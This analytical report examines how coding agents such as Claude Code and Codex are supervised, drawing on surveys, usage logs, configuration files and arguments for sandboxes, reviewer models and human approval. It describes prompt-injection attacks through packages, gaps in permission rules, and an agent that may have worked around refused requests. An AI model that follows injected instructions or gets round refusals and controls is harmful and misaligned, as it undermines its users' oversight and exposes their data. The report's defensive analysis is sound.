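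Wang and colleagues give the fullest case for leaving such judgements to people. A request like "fix this bug" leaves out much of what a reviewer needs to know, and a better model can't supply facts that only the user has. For the shop, one such fact might be which database holds the real orders. A reviewing model can also be manipulated in the same ways as the agent it reviews. Wang and colleagues contrast such a model with a rule that lets an agent read only the project folder. The rule always settles whether a file may be read, whereas a model has to estimate whether opening the computer's password file could help to fix a web application.

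The argument against replacing rules with a model is strong, but auto mode mainly replaced approval prompts. A tired developer asked to approve `npm test` may know which database is live but have no reason to think of it. Wang and colleagues are just as critical of the prompts, which they say turn users into "OK-button machines". They would allow low-risk actions automatically and ask a person about risky ones. Auto mode also allows low-risk actions automatically, but it usually blocks risky ones first and involves the user only if the agent can't find another way.

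Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), at a German research centre, doubt both human and model approval of single actions. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, they expect most developers to eventually give in and click "allow all". They also argue that if someone can trick one agent into malicious actions, two may be no harder to trick. Their tool, Terok, treats the coding agent as untrusted and lets it work freely inside a container, on the principle that no secrets should be within its reach. They still want a person to review the finished code. This approach would drop approval of single actions, by a person or a model, but keep human approval of the results.

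Simon Willison also trusts access restrictions more than automated review. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he worries about prompt injection. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download extra files before running the tests, using a command that actually steals data. The command would look like ordinary setup, and he isn't sure how any version of auto mode could stop it.

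Anthropic argues that the switch to auto mode tightens control compared with what users do in practice. By its own count, users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study it commissioned, the reviewing model caught most of the planted dangerous commands, while human testers missed most of them. The treatment of broad allow rules supports the argument more directly. Before the switch, a developer who had allowed every Python command to save time had no check on most of what the agent could do, whereas a model now reviews those commands.

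Anthropic has something to gain from fewer interruptions. It promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours, and reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests, though the teams that adopted it early may have been more productive anyway. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves instead of relying on the reviewing model alone.

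Control became looser for developers who read every prompt carefully, unless they switch back to Manual mode, and tighter for those who approved everything or had allowed every Python command, since they now have a check they lacked before.

Before August, the defaults of both Claude Code and Codex could serve as evidence that vendors thought a person should approve an agent's actions. Now only Codex's default can, if OpenAI hasn't changed it since June.

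## What developers and firms say in surveys and interviews

Vendors choose the defaults, but most of the industry uses agents rather than selling them, so a consensus would have to include developers and their employers. Researchers have surveyed or interviewed both groups, though none of the studies covers a representative sample of the profession.

### Which permissions developers grant

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, give the fullest account of how developers decide what an agent may do. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, most of them users of Claude Code, and based a survey on their answers. Of the 115 people surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The other eight said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

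| Request | Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Access in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with a clearly bounded scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Something that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
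| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Root access | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never grant | 23.4% |

"More likely" and "less likely" compare a request with other requests, so the 98.1% doesn't mean that nearly everyone gives agents unrestricted read access. The "never" answers are firmer, but even for root access, 44% of respondents did not say they would always refuse.

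In the online shop, some of these answers would conflict. Most respondents would keep sensitive data from an agent, and interviewees ruled out passwords and credentials. But respondents worry least about letting an agent read, and the shop's agent gets the live database's password by reading the `.env` file. A developer who wants to keep passwords from the agent could still give it this one by letting it read the whole project folder.

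Respondents do value limits outside the model. They preferred isolated environments, and 56.1% wanted finer controls over what agents can access. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time, which is also the argument for the enforcement reading. But only 50.5% said they set limits before the agent starts, and that answer covered both configuration and skills, which are files of instructions that the model may not follow. The share using enforced constraints could therefore be well under half.

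### How closely developers read the prompts

Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true figure is higher.

People may also overrate their own attention. In the same questionnaire, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, far more than said they read the requests carefully. The lower figure is probably more accurate, and it fits better with the 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported in March.

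About three quarters of respondents check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but a routine request such as the shop's `npm test` would still be approved without a careful check. Time pressure also weakens the habit. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a job due in three hours.

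Some developers still want permission prompts. In the survey, 22.4% of respondents refuse to give blanket permission and prefer that the agent ask each time. Participants in an experiment by Ting Yan mostly chose "ask" when they could have set standing rules instead.

A developer who refuses a request can't always tell whether the agent has respected the refusal. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, if the shop's developer refuses a migration command, the agent could reasonably conclude that the developer objects to that command but not to changing the live table.

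Human review of the finished work has broader support than careful reading of prompts. Of the 115 respondents, 73.9% said they manually review an agent's changes, but 40.2% of the 107 said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

These percentages describe the people who answered, not developers in general. Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar channels, which tend to attract people with strong opinions about agents. They also relied on self-reports and did not observe participants at work. The interviews began before Claude Code made auto mode its default, so some of the habits interviewees described concern prompts that users now see less often.

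### What developers do when someone is watching

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to vibe coding, in which a person trusts the agent and doesn't carefully read the code it writes.

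Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, who were working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent drive the coding and didn't necessarily read the code it wrote, but they watched its decisions closely, and two of them rejected software packages it tried to install. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly to explain how the parts of the program fitted together. Two developers had plans with more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time.

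In the survey, no respondent thought agents were suitable for completely autonomous work. Huang and colleagues looked for enthusiasts by emailing 4,141 people active on AI-related GitHub projects. Their agreement that agents need supervision is stronger evidence than the same answer from sceptics would be, although only 6% of those emailed replied.

Huang and colleagues give four reasons why experienced developers keep control:

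- They value principles of software engineering that are hard to instil fully in an agent.
- They work on production software that other people depend on, not on throwaway projects.
- Their requirements are usually fixed and they know the code well, so there is little room for exploration, and an agent without their knowledge needs frustrating rounds of correction.
- When an agent's solution fails in a field they don't know, fixing it can take a long time.

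These are mostly reasons to worry about bad code and wasted time. They support human review of the result, which is half of the approval reading, but they don't show whether developers think a sandbox should be on. They may also weaken as agents improve. The people Huang and colleagues watched in 2025 were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The researchers accept that better tools may reduce the need to read every line, but they expect production software to keep needing human supervision.

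A smaller study gives some evidence that developers set limits on their agents without being told to. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security between November 2025 and January 2026 for *From Preventive to Reactive*. One had removed his agent's permission to write files because it kept making changes he hadn't intended. Another wrote a configuration file to set expectations for the agent's behaviour, and a third insisted on reviewing each proposed change separately. They had developed these habits without formal guidance from their employers.

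Unlike the vendors, these developers agreed independently, but only the one who took away write access had clearly moved from an instruction to an enforced constraint. The developer who reviewed each change separately already had strong views about control when he discovered, during the study, that the agent could run scripts on his computer, which alarmed him.

After the interviews, 14 of the developers completed a programming task with Google's Gemini CLI agent. None mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. Some may have taken less care because it was only a study, and one said he wouldn't have accepted the same result in his job. But Bappy and colleagues had primed them to think about security by discussing it just beforehand, so their performance is still a reason to discount what developers say about their own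 caution.

### Where Microsoft's developers draw the line

The best-sampled evidence on how much autonomy developers want comes from a single company, Microsoft. In July 2025, researchers emailed a survey to 8,000 of its developers across different roles and regions and got 860 usable responses. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analyses what the developers wanted AI to do and what they wanted it not to do.

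The developers put four conditions on the tools they wanted:

- explicit limits on the tool's authority
- access to no more than its work requires
- a record of where its output came from
- a signal when it is uncertain

Choudhuri and colleagues call the pattern "bounded delegation", meaning that developers wanted AI to take over the work surrounding their craft but not the craft itself. The conditions are close to the claim that autonomous agents must work under explicit constraints, and the condition on access is the principle of least privilege that industry bodies and governments recommend.

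A second paper, *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), sorts 1,535 answers from 448 developers by the most autonomy the developer would accept. Its counts of invitations, replies and exclusions exactly match those of the first paper, so the two almost certainly use the same survey and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

In 74% of the answers, developers wanted the AI's work to require sign-off before it took effect, or wanted the AI only to make suggestions or to stay out altogether. In another 10%, they would let the AI decide and act unless they vetoed it. In the remaining 16%, they accepted full automation. The typical developer wanted sign-off for coding, testing and infrastructure, but only suggestions for design and planning. Of all the surveys, this one gives the strongest support for the approval reading, but it also shows that a sizeable minority of developers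 reject that reading for at least some of their work.

The minority may be larger than it looks. The survey asked, "What aspects of your [...] activities do you not want AI to handle and why?" Choudhuri and colleagues left out 412 people whose answers they judged to have no substance, including replies such as "no" and "n/a", which a developer with no objections could easily have written. About 8% of the answers also fell between two levels, and the researchers counted each at the lower one.

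The two papers suggest different things about whether the limits developers set on AI will change. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri and colleagues think better models alone are unlikely to change them, because developers set limits even on tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle. Developers wanted to keep work they enjoyed or felt answerable for. In *AI Where It Matters* (2025), which seems to be an earlier paper from the same survey, one developer says they can't delegate the final code review because "my approval puts my name on it", which would still be true with a more capable model.

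But Choudhuri and colleagues find in *You Shall Not Pass!* that developers with more experience of AI tools accept more autonomy, as do those who are more comfortable with risk. Years spent developing software made no clear difference. Using AI may make people more willing to delegate, or people who like delegating may use AI more. A survey taken at one time can't separate the two. If using AI is the cause, the 74% should have fallen since July 2025.

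Opposition to autonomy is stronger where agents could change live systems. In *What Should I Do?* (2026), a study of guidelines for using AI in software engineering, participants wanted a person to approve or carry out consequential changes to production. They also favoured firewalls, sandboxes and identity controls around the AI. One participant thought agents should be able to fix routine production problems, but still wanted a human to stay in control.

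### What firms report

Surveys of firms cover AI agents of every kind, not only coding agents, and managers usually answer them. For a report published in January 2026, the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents, while 74% expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027.

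Deloitte restates the 21% as a finding that approximately 80% of organisations lack mature governance capabilities, and gives "clear boundaries for agents" as an example of those capabilities. The finding suggests that firms think they have more to do, which fits with the accounts of the developers who had to invent their own restrictions. It doesn't show that four in five firms let agents act without limits, because a firm that strictly limits its agents but hasn't finished its audit system could reasonably describe its governance as immature.

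Another 2026 survey, by the IT services company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research, covered 500 enterprises. According to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents were doing simple, rules-based tasks.

Infosys and HfS attribute this caution to a lack of governance, data access and accountability, and to weak defences against attacks on agents. If they are right, many firms are restricting agents because they aren't ready to loosen the limits. These firms agree about what to do in 2026, but they might remove many of the limits once they felt prepared. Deloitte and Infosys also sell services to companies adopting AI, so they benefit when executives worry that their companies have fallen behind.

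### Senior engineers who disagree

Discussions among senior engineers can reveal disagreements that surveys tend to obscure. In February 2026 the software author Martin Fowler brought industry leaders together in Utah to discuss how AI was changing their profession. He and the consultancy Thoughtworks held a second retreat in Engelberg, Switzerland, in June. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) describes the 40 sessions at Engelberg as informal and "sometimes even argumentative".

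Participants there questioned manual code review, the check that most surveyed developers rely on. Nobody in the room could cite data on how many defects it catches, and Thoughtworks advises technical leaders to stop treating it as a guarantee of quality and to improve automated testing instead. This challenges the approval reading because approval may accomplish little, but it doesn't claim that agents deserve to be trusted.

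One participant was willing to hand over everything except the acceptance criteria, the description of what a correct result looks like. Acceptance criteria define when the work is finished, but they don't limit what the agent does along the way. If the shop's only criterion is that the test passes, an agent could empty the orders table and still meet it. A developer who set no other limits would not meet even the minimal reading.

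Others worried about losing human judgement and care, and wanted people to stay visibly in charge of decisions that need judgement while agents did much of the building. Participants broadly trusted agents to diagnose faults in live systems but disagreed about what should happen next. Some thought agents could eventually repair certain faults alone. Others wanted agents to offer a person a choice of repairs, and a few objected even to that, because a suggested repair can bias the person deciding.

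Thoughtworks itself recommends matching an agent's autonomy to the risk instead of adopting a uniform policy. That advice fits a consensus that agents need limits, but not a single rule about who must approve what. The report does not give the number of people who held each view, and the participants were mostly senior technologists, executives and consultants.

### Which reading the answers support, and who is missing

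The minimal reading has nearly universal support. Support for the approval reading is strong when approval means reviewing the result or signing off on a change to production, and much weaker when it means reading every prompt. The enforcement reading is harder to assess because most of the studies asked what AI should be allowed to do, not whether the model or other software should enforce the limit. Developers' preference for isolated environments and restricted access suggests support for this reading.

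These findings depend on who answered. Only the Microsoft researchers invited people at random, and only within one company, where about one in seven replied. Of the 99 respondents in Huang and colleagues' survey, 97 were men. Salerno and colleagues' questionnaire reached nobody working in China, and Bappy and colleagues interviewed nobody with more than five years' experience.

The people most likely to reject limits are also the easiest for surveys to miss. The eight respondents who had never noticed a permission request skipped Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, but some of them may have been running agents with the prompts turned off. None of the surveys looked separately at teams like the one at StrongDM, which ships code that nobody has read. At the other extreme, the developer surveys excluded people who don't use AI tools, some of whom presumably think agents are too dangerous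 to use.

The surveys of developers also leave out non-developers who build software with AI. Thoughtworks mentions an accountant who made an app with Copilot and accidentally exposed customer data to the internet after the AI suggested a way to put the app online.

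## What records of use show

Developers tend to overrate how careful they are when they answer surveys, so it helps to compare their answers with logs and configuration files. The companies that sell the agents own most of the logs, and Anthropic has published the most complete figures.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how the habits of Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025 changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, in which Claude works without any manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic published this in February, before it introduced auto mode, so no second model was checking those actions either.

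More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because interrupting partly replaces approving. Developers who approve each command can object before it runs, so they rarely have a reason to stop Claude midway. Once they switch approvals off, they can only watch and interrupt. Auto-approval is also counted by session and interruptions by turn, so one auto-approved session can contain several interruptions or none.

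Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring their agents, which is plausible, though they seem to be monitoring the quality of the work more than its safety. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. None of the common reasons clearly involves stopping a dangerous action, though "doing too much" might cover a few such cases. Interrupting also works only if the user notices in time, and the online shop's tests could empty the orders table in under a second.

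Experience may not explain the change in people's habits. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged roughly five a day since September, and these heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, some of the rise could also come from people changing a setting that never suited them. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, so people don't always intervene more as they gain experience.

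Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it stops for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Of all the times it stopped itself, 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Stopping for approval gives the user a chance to object, but it isn't an enforced constraint because the model determines when to stop.

The same study covers nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. About half the calls were in software engineering. 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and a person appeared to be involved in 73%. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Someone worried about risk might want the opposite, though complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous.

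These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there was none, while some safeguards may not have been visible to it. They suggest that most agents in use meet the minimal reading, but about a fifth of the calls showed no sign of a safeguard.

### What the August figures count

Anthropic published another set of figures in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The figures are easy to misread because they use several different units.

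| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 97% of permission prompts approved | Individual requests, in sessions where prompts still appear | How many requests deserved a refusal |
| 39% of plans rejected | Plans that Claude presented for approval | Whether the user saw a danger or wanted a different approach |
| 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode | Sessions, so frequent users count more | Whether the agent was in an isolated environment |
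| 62% of users had bypassed checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | People who had done either at least once | How often they did it, and how much they allowed |
| 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands | People who had created such a rule by June 2026 | How broad the rule was |

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because most requests are presumably harmless and a careful developer would approve those too. Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, approve at similar rates. OpenAI's approves about 99% of the requests it sees and Cursor's about 96%, although the mix of actions differs between products. The share of dangerous requests that people refuse would be more useful to know, but measuring it takes an experiment.

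The 97% figure is also subject to a selection effect. Developers who find prompts most annoying can turn them off or write rules to avoid them, so their habits no longer count towards it. The people still answering prompts may be more careful than average, or may never have looked at the settings.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject, to show that people push back when they have something worth reading. But users can reject a plan because the agent is about to build the wrong thing, without seeing any danger in it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is consistent with this. A model reviewed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026 and attributed each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how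 to do it, such as which commands to run.

Many developers therefore keep control of the goal and leave the individual actions to the agent. In the shop example, a plan to add the currency column, update the code and run the tests would look correct. But it would probably leave out which database the tests connect to, so a developer who read the plan closely could still approve the run that deletes the orders.

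The 25% of sessions in this mode are harder to explain away, but the figure doesn't show whether they ran under enforced limits. If everyone followed Anthropic's advice to use the mode only in isolated environments, a quarter of sessions relied on a sandbox or container instead of prompts, as the enforcement reading recommends. If users mostly ran the agent on their own laptops, a quarter of sessions had almost no enforced limits.

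The 62% figure is weaker evidence because it includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` and people who bypass every check.

The rules counted in the 49.5% also vary widely in breadth. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which has much the same effect. It doesn't say clearly whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule used it to effectively remove the limit; in the second, about a quarter of all users did.

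Anthropic had a decision to defend, and nearly all these numbers make the old prompts look bad. It gave no sample sizes, and outsiders can't recalculate the numbers because they don't have the logs. The finding that a quarter of sessions start with the checks off is a little easier to believe, because it reflects poorly on Anthropic's own product. Still, a company's account of why its customers needed a new default should be checked against data that someone else collected.

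### Public settings files

In January, the security company UpGuard (2026) published an analysis of 18,470 Claude Code permission files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. Anyone can download files like these and repeat the count.

It found that 22.2% of the files let Claude delete files with the `rm` command without asking, 19.7% let it push code to a remote repository, 14.5% let it run Python, and 14.4% let it run Node. It also found that 29.0% allowed `find`, a search tool with an option that runs any other command. Some of these developers probably didn't know how much they had permitted.

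Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. This is partly because Claude Code prompts users who keep approving similar actions to add an allow rule with a click, but has no comparable prompt for deny rules. Deny rules can also be in other settings files, including ones an administrator controls, so the share of developers protected by one could be higher.

UpGuard treats each file as a user, but one person can have many projects. Developers normally keep these personal files out of public repositories, so the people who published them may be less careful than most. UpGuard also sells security services. Its percentages for Python and Node are lower than Anthropic's combined 43%, but they count files rather than people and date from five months earlier, so they can't confirm the exact level. They do show that overly broad permissions were common before Anthropic had a new default to justify.

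### What OpenAI and Cursor report

OpenAI saw similar habits among Codex users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users switching to Full Access mode to escape approval prompts. It also reports that a "sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another Codex agent with its checks turned off.

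Records of use also show how many actions an agent can take inside a sandbox without review. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed review. Under manual approval, each of those 720 would have interrupted a person. OpenAI's reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

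This is good evidence that a company can do most of its agent work inside an enforced boundary. OpenAI says it doesn't give Codex open-ended network access, and its published managed settings permit only sandboxed modes. But OpenAI has more expertise and more reason to be careful than a typical customer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratios depend on the task and setup.

By the end of April, most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed at OpenAI came from sessions using the reviewing model. Cursor has since made a similar reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats using it interrupt the user. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

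All three companies have an interest in fewer interruptions, but they are competitors and still report the same problem with prompts. Their figures are evidence against the part of the approval reading that expects a person to approve actions one at a time, but not against asking people about a few serious actions.

Growth in use also makes it less practical to approve each command individually. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A developer with three agents working on tasks of that size is unlikely to read each command as it arrives.

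### The limits that projects write down

Repositories can also show which limits developers choose, because many teams store their agents' configuration alongside the code. In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) examined 32,564 established open-source projects in February 2026 and found configuration for coding agents in 2,853, or about 9%.

Of those 2,853 projects, 90.6% had a context file, and often that was all they had. Settings files and hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in the agent's work, can enforce limits outside the model, but neither appeared in more than 20% of the projects configured for Claude Code. Cursor's rules appeared in 72.8% of its projects, but like context files, they are instructions. Gemini was the exception, with settings files in 62.3% of its projects, though a settings file needn't contain any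 restrictions.

This evidence only weakly supports the enforcement reading in practice, but it probably understates how much enforcement there is. Developers usually keep personal settings out of the repository, and a team that runs its agent in a container may leave no trace of that in the files Galster and colleagues searched. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) found permission limits in fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files, but its detection method was unreliable, and the paper presents a tool to fix the lack of limits it reports.

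Many context files also appear to contain no security rules. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August and searched them for sentences with words such as "must", "never" and "do not". A model identified 870 of these sentences as security rules, spread across 201 files. The search found none in the other 280, but it misses about a third of security rules, so some of those files will have had one. Even so, many projects evidently use a context file to explain how the code works rather than to restrict the agent.

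Yan mainly asked how many of the 870 rules Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control, such as a deny rule or a sandbox setting, without the developer writing extra code. A control counted only if it covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and whose approval was needed. The model found a match for 144 rules, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 sentences without seeing the model's answers, and their labels showed that the model had matched too many rules. After they settled their disagreements, the estimate was 4.4% under the strictest standard and 14.3% under a looser one.

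Two of Yan's examples show why so few rules qualify. A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by recognising the command, but it can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because permission rules don't read the contents of files. Rules with conditions are also hard to enforce. If a project allows publishing only as part of a release, a deny rule would block every attempt to publish, and a rule that requires approval would require it every time.

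A strict sandbox would come close to enforcing the shop's instruction "don't touch the live database", but a permission rule would not. The developer would have to work that out, because Claude Code doesn't indicate which instructions in CLAUDE.md are backed by a control.

Yan measured whether a suitable control exists, not whether anyone had switched it on, so the share of rules that built-in controls fully enforced may be even lower. But a team could enforce an unmatched rule in other ways, such as scanning for secrets automatically before each commit or running the agent somewhere it can't reach any. The sample also leans towards small, recent projects, and 58% of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity. When Yan ran the model on a second collection of files, it again matched a minority of the rules (25.1%).

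The low percentages therefore don't show that developers reject the enforcement reading. Claude Code has no ready-made way to enforce most of the rules in a CLAUDE.md file. Developers who leave the deny list empty have less of an excuse, since a deny rule for a dangerous command takes one line.

### Whether people check the finished code

*SWE-chat*, a Stanford paper by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), provides the best outside evidence on human review of the result, the other half of the approval reading. It covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories, whose developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions and links them to the code they commit. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

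Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newer users. After the agent had finished, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. Of the code that agents produced, 59.4% ended up in a commit, and developers chose not to keep most of the rest. These users were clearly judging the results, even if many did so by running the program instead of reading every line.

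But people may be checking less as agents write more. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. It grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. In those sessions people kept 65.0% of the agent's code, compared with 55.9% when they and the agent both wrote code. The agent may have done better work, or the users may have looked less closely. An automated scan found about 3.8 times as many new security flaws per line in vibe-coded commits as in code people wrote themselves, so whatever checking took place missed many flaws.

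People who agree to publish their sessions are unlikely to be typical, and open-source projects may review code differently from how a bank does. The logs also stop at the commit, so they don't show whether a colleague later read the code in a pull request and refused to merge it.

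## The arguments for and against limiting agents

Developers could favour limits out of habit or drop them out of impatience, so their behaviour isn't enough to show whether limits are a good idea. There are four main arguments for limits. Few opponents object to every limit, and most object to requiring constant approval or human review of code.

### Actions nobody can undo

Agents make mistakes. Most take only time to fix, but some permanently destroy data or send it where the user can't get it back. An agent should therefore not be able to take an irreversible action until something other than the agent has checked it.

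*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a false alarm from 1980. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People found the error by comparing different warning systems, a check that a machine authorized to respond immediately might not have made.

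The best reply is that irreversible actions are rare. Of the nearly one million tool calls that Anthropic studied, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the argument justifies checking about one action in 125. Developers can also reduce that share. With nightly database backups, the online shop would lose at most a day's orders if an agent emptied the orders table.

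The reply is right that few actions need a check, but someone still has to identify them. Claude used context to classify which calls were irreversible, and it would probably have classified `npm test` as harmless. The argument is therefore strongest for limits on what an agent can access, because those protect the orders even when nobody has recognised the danger.

### Text that misleads an agent

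Prompt injection works because a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's. Strangers write much of what a coding agent reads, including software packages and their documentation, so an attacker can sometimes direct the agent, with all the access its user gave it. Any limit meant to stop such an attack has to keep working after the model starts following the attacker's instructions.

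This argument supports the enforcement reading more directly than any other, because an attacker who controls the model can make it ignore its instructions. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem gets worse when an agent can write and run its own code. A developer who gives an agent a fixed set of tools can, for example, block all communication with third parties, but an agent that writes new code may open routes the developer never thought of.

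However, models are getting harder to fool. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to fool its newest models in auto mode succeeded. Willison (2026) would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but wants more independent confirmation. He had predicted that coding agents would suffer a security failure in 2026 comparable to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and says he would like to be wrong.

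An attacker may need only a very low success rate, because one set of instructions planted in a popular package can reach thousands of agents. Better models make each attack less likely to work, but developers would still be wise to move valuable passwords out of the project folder.

### Small errors over long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, regardless of how the other steps went, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is then *pⁿ*, which falls quickly as tasks get longer.

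| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish only 37% of 100-step tasks. People should therefore limit how many steps an agent takes before something checks its work.

The steps in a real task aren't independent. If the shop's agent wrongly decides early on that the live database is a practice copy, several later steps will go wrong for the same reason. When errors cluster, more runs are flawless than the formula predicts, but the bad runs are worse.

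An agent may also become less reliable as a task goes on. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) cites a rule of thumb from Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, that agents work well for three to ten steps and start to lose track of the task after twenty. If that is right, the formula overestimates reliability on long tasks.

The most effective reply is that one wrong step doesn't necessarily ruin the result, because agents run tests, read the error messages and correct themselves. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that long coding runs began to "compound correctness rather than error" after an update to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 came out in October 2024.

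McCarthy, the chief technology officer of StrongDM, gives no error rates. But if an agent with a 99% success rate per step corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective rate rises to 99.9%, and it finishes about 90% of 100-step tasks.

An agent can correct a mistake only if a check exposes it, and frequent checks save a lot of work. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, and a check always catches an error. If the only check comes at the end, the agent needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. If a check comes after every ten steps, and the agent redoes only the block that failed, the average falls to about 111 steps.

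A good set of automated tests can do this checking, so the argument supports frequent checks but doesn't require a person to perform them. The argument also concerns whether the final result is correct, not whether a step does lasting damage along the way. If one of ten steps empties an orders table, redoing all ten won't restore the data.

### Someone has to answer for the result

The argument from accountability supports the approval reading more directly than the others do:

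1. When software harms a customer, someone must explain what happened and bear the consequences.
2. An agent can't bear consequences.
3. A person can answer for a change only if they understood it well enough to judge it and had the chance to refuse it.
4. So a person must decide what goes into production.

Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, bases his argument on the second premise. He argues that agents can choose and route work within a policy, but "only people inherit consequences". In his view, whoever accepts the work must be able to explain why it was safe and what they will do if it turns out not to be.

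The third premise is easier to dispute, because people constantly answer for work they haven't checked. An airline's chief executive, for example, answers for engines that other people inspected. Osmani accepts much of this, and thinks engineers can stay out of the agent's step-by-step work if they set its constraints, check samples of its output, keep evidence for audits and take responsibility for the decision to release it.

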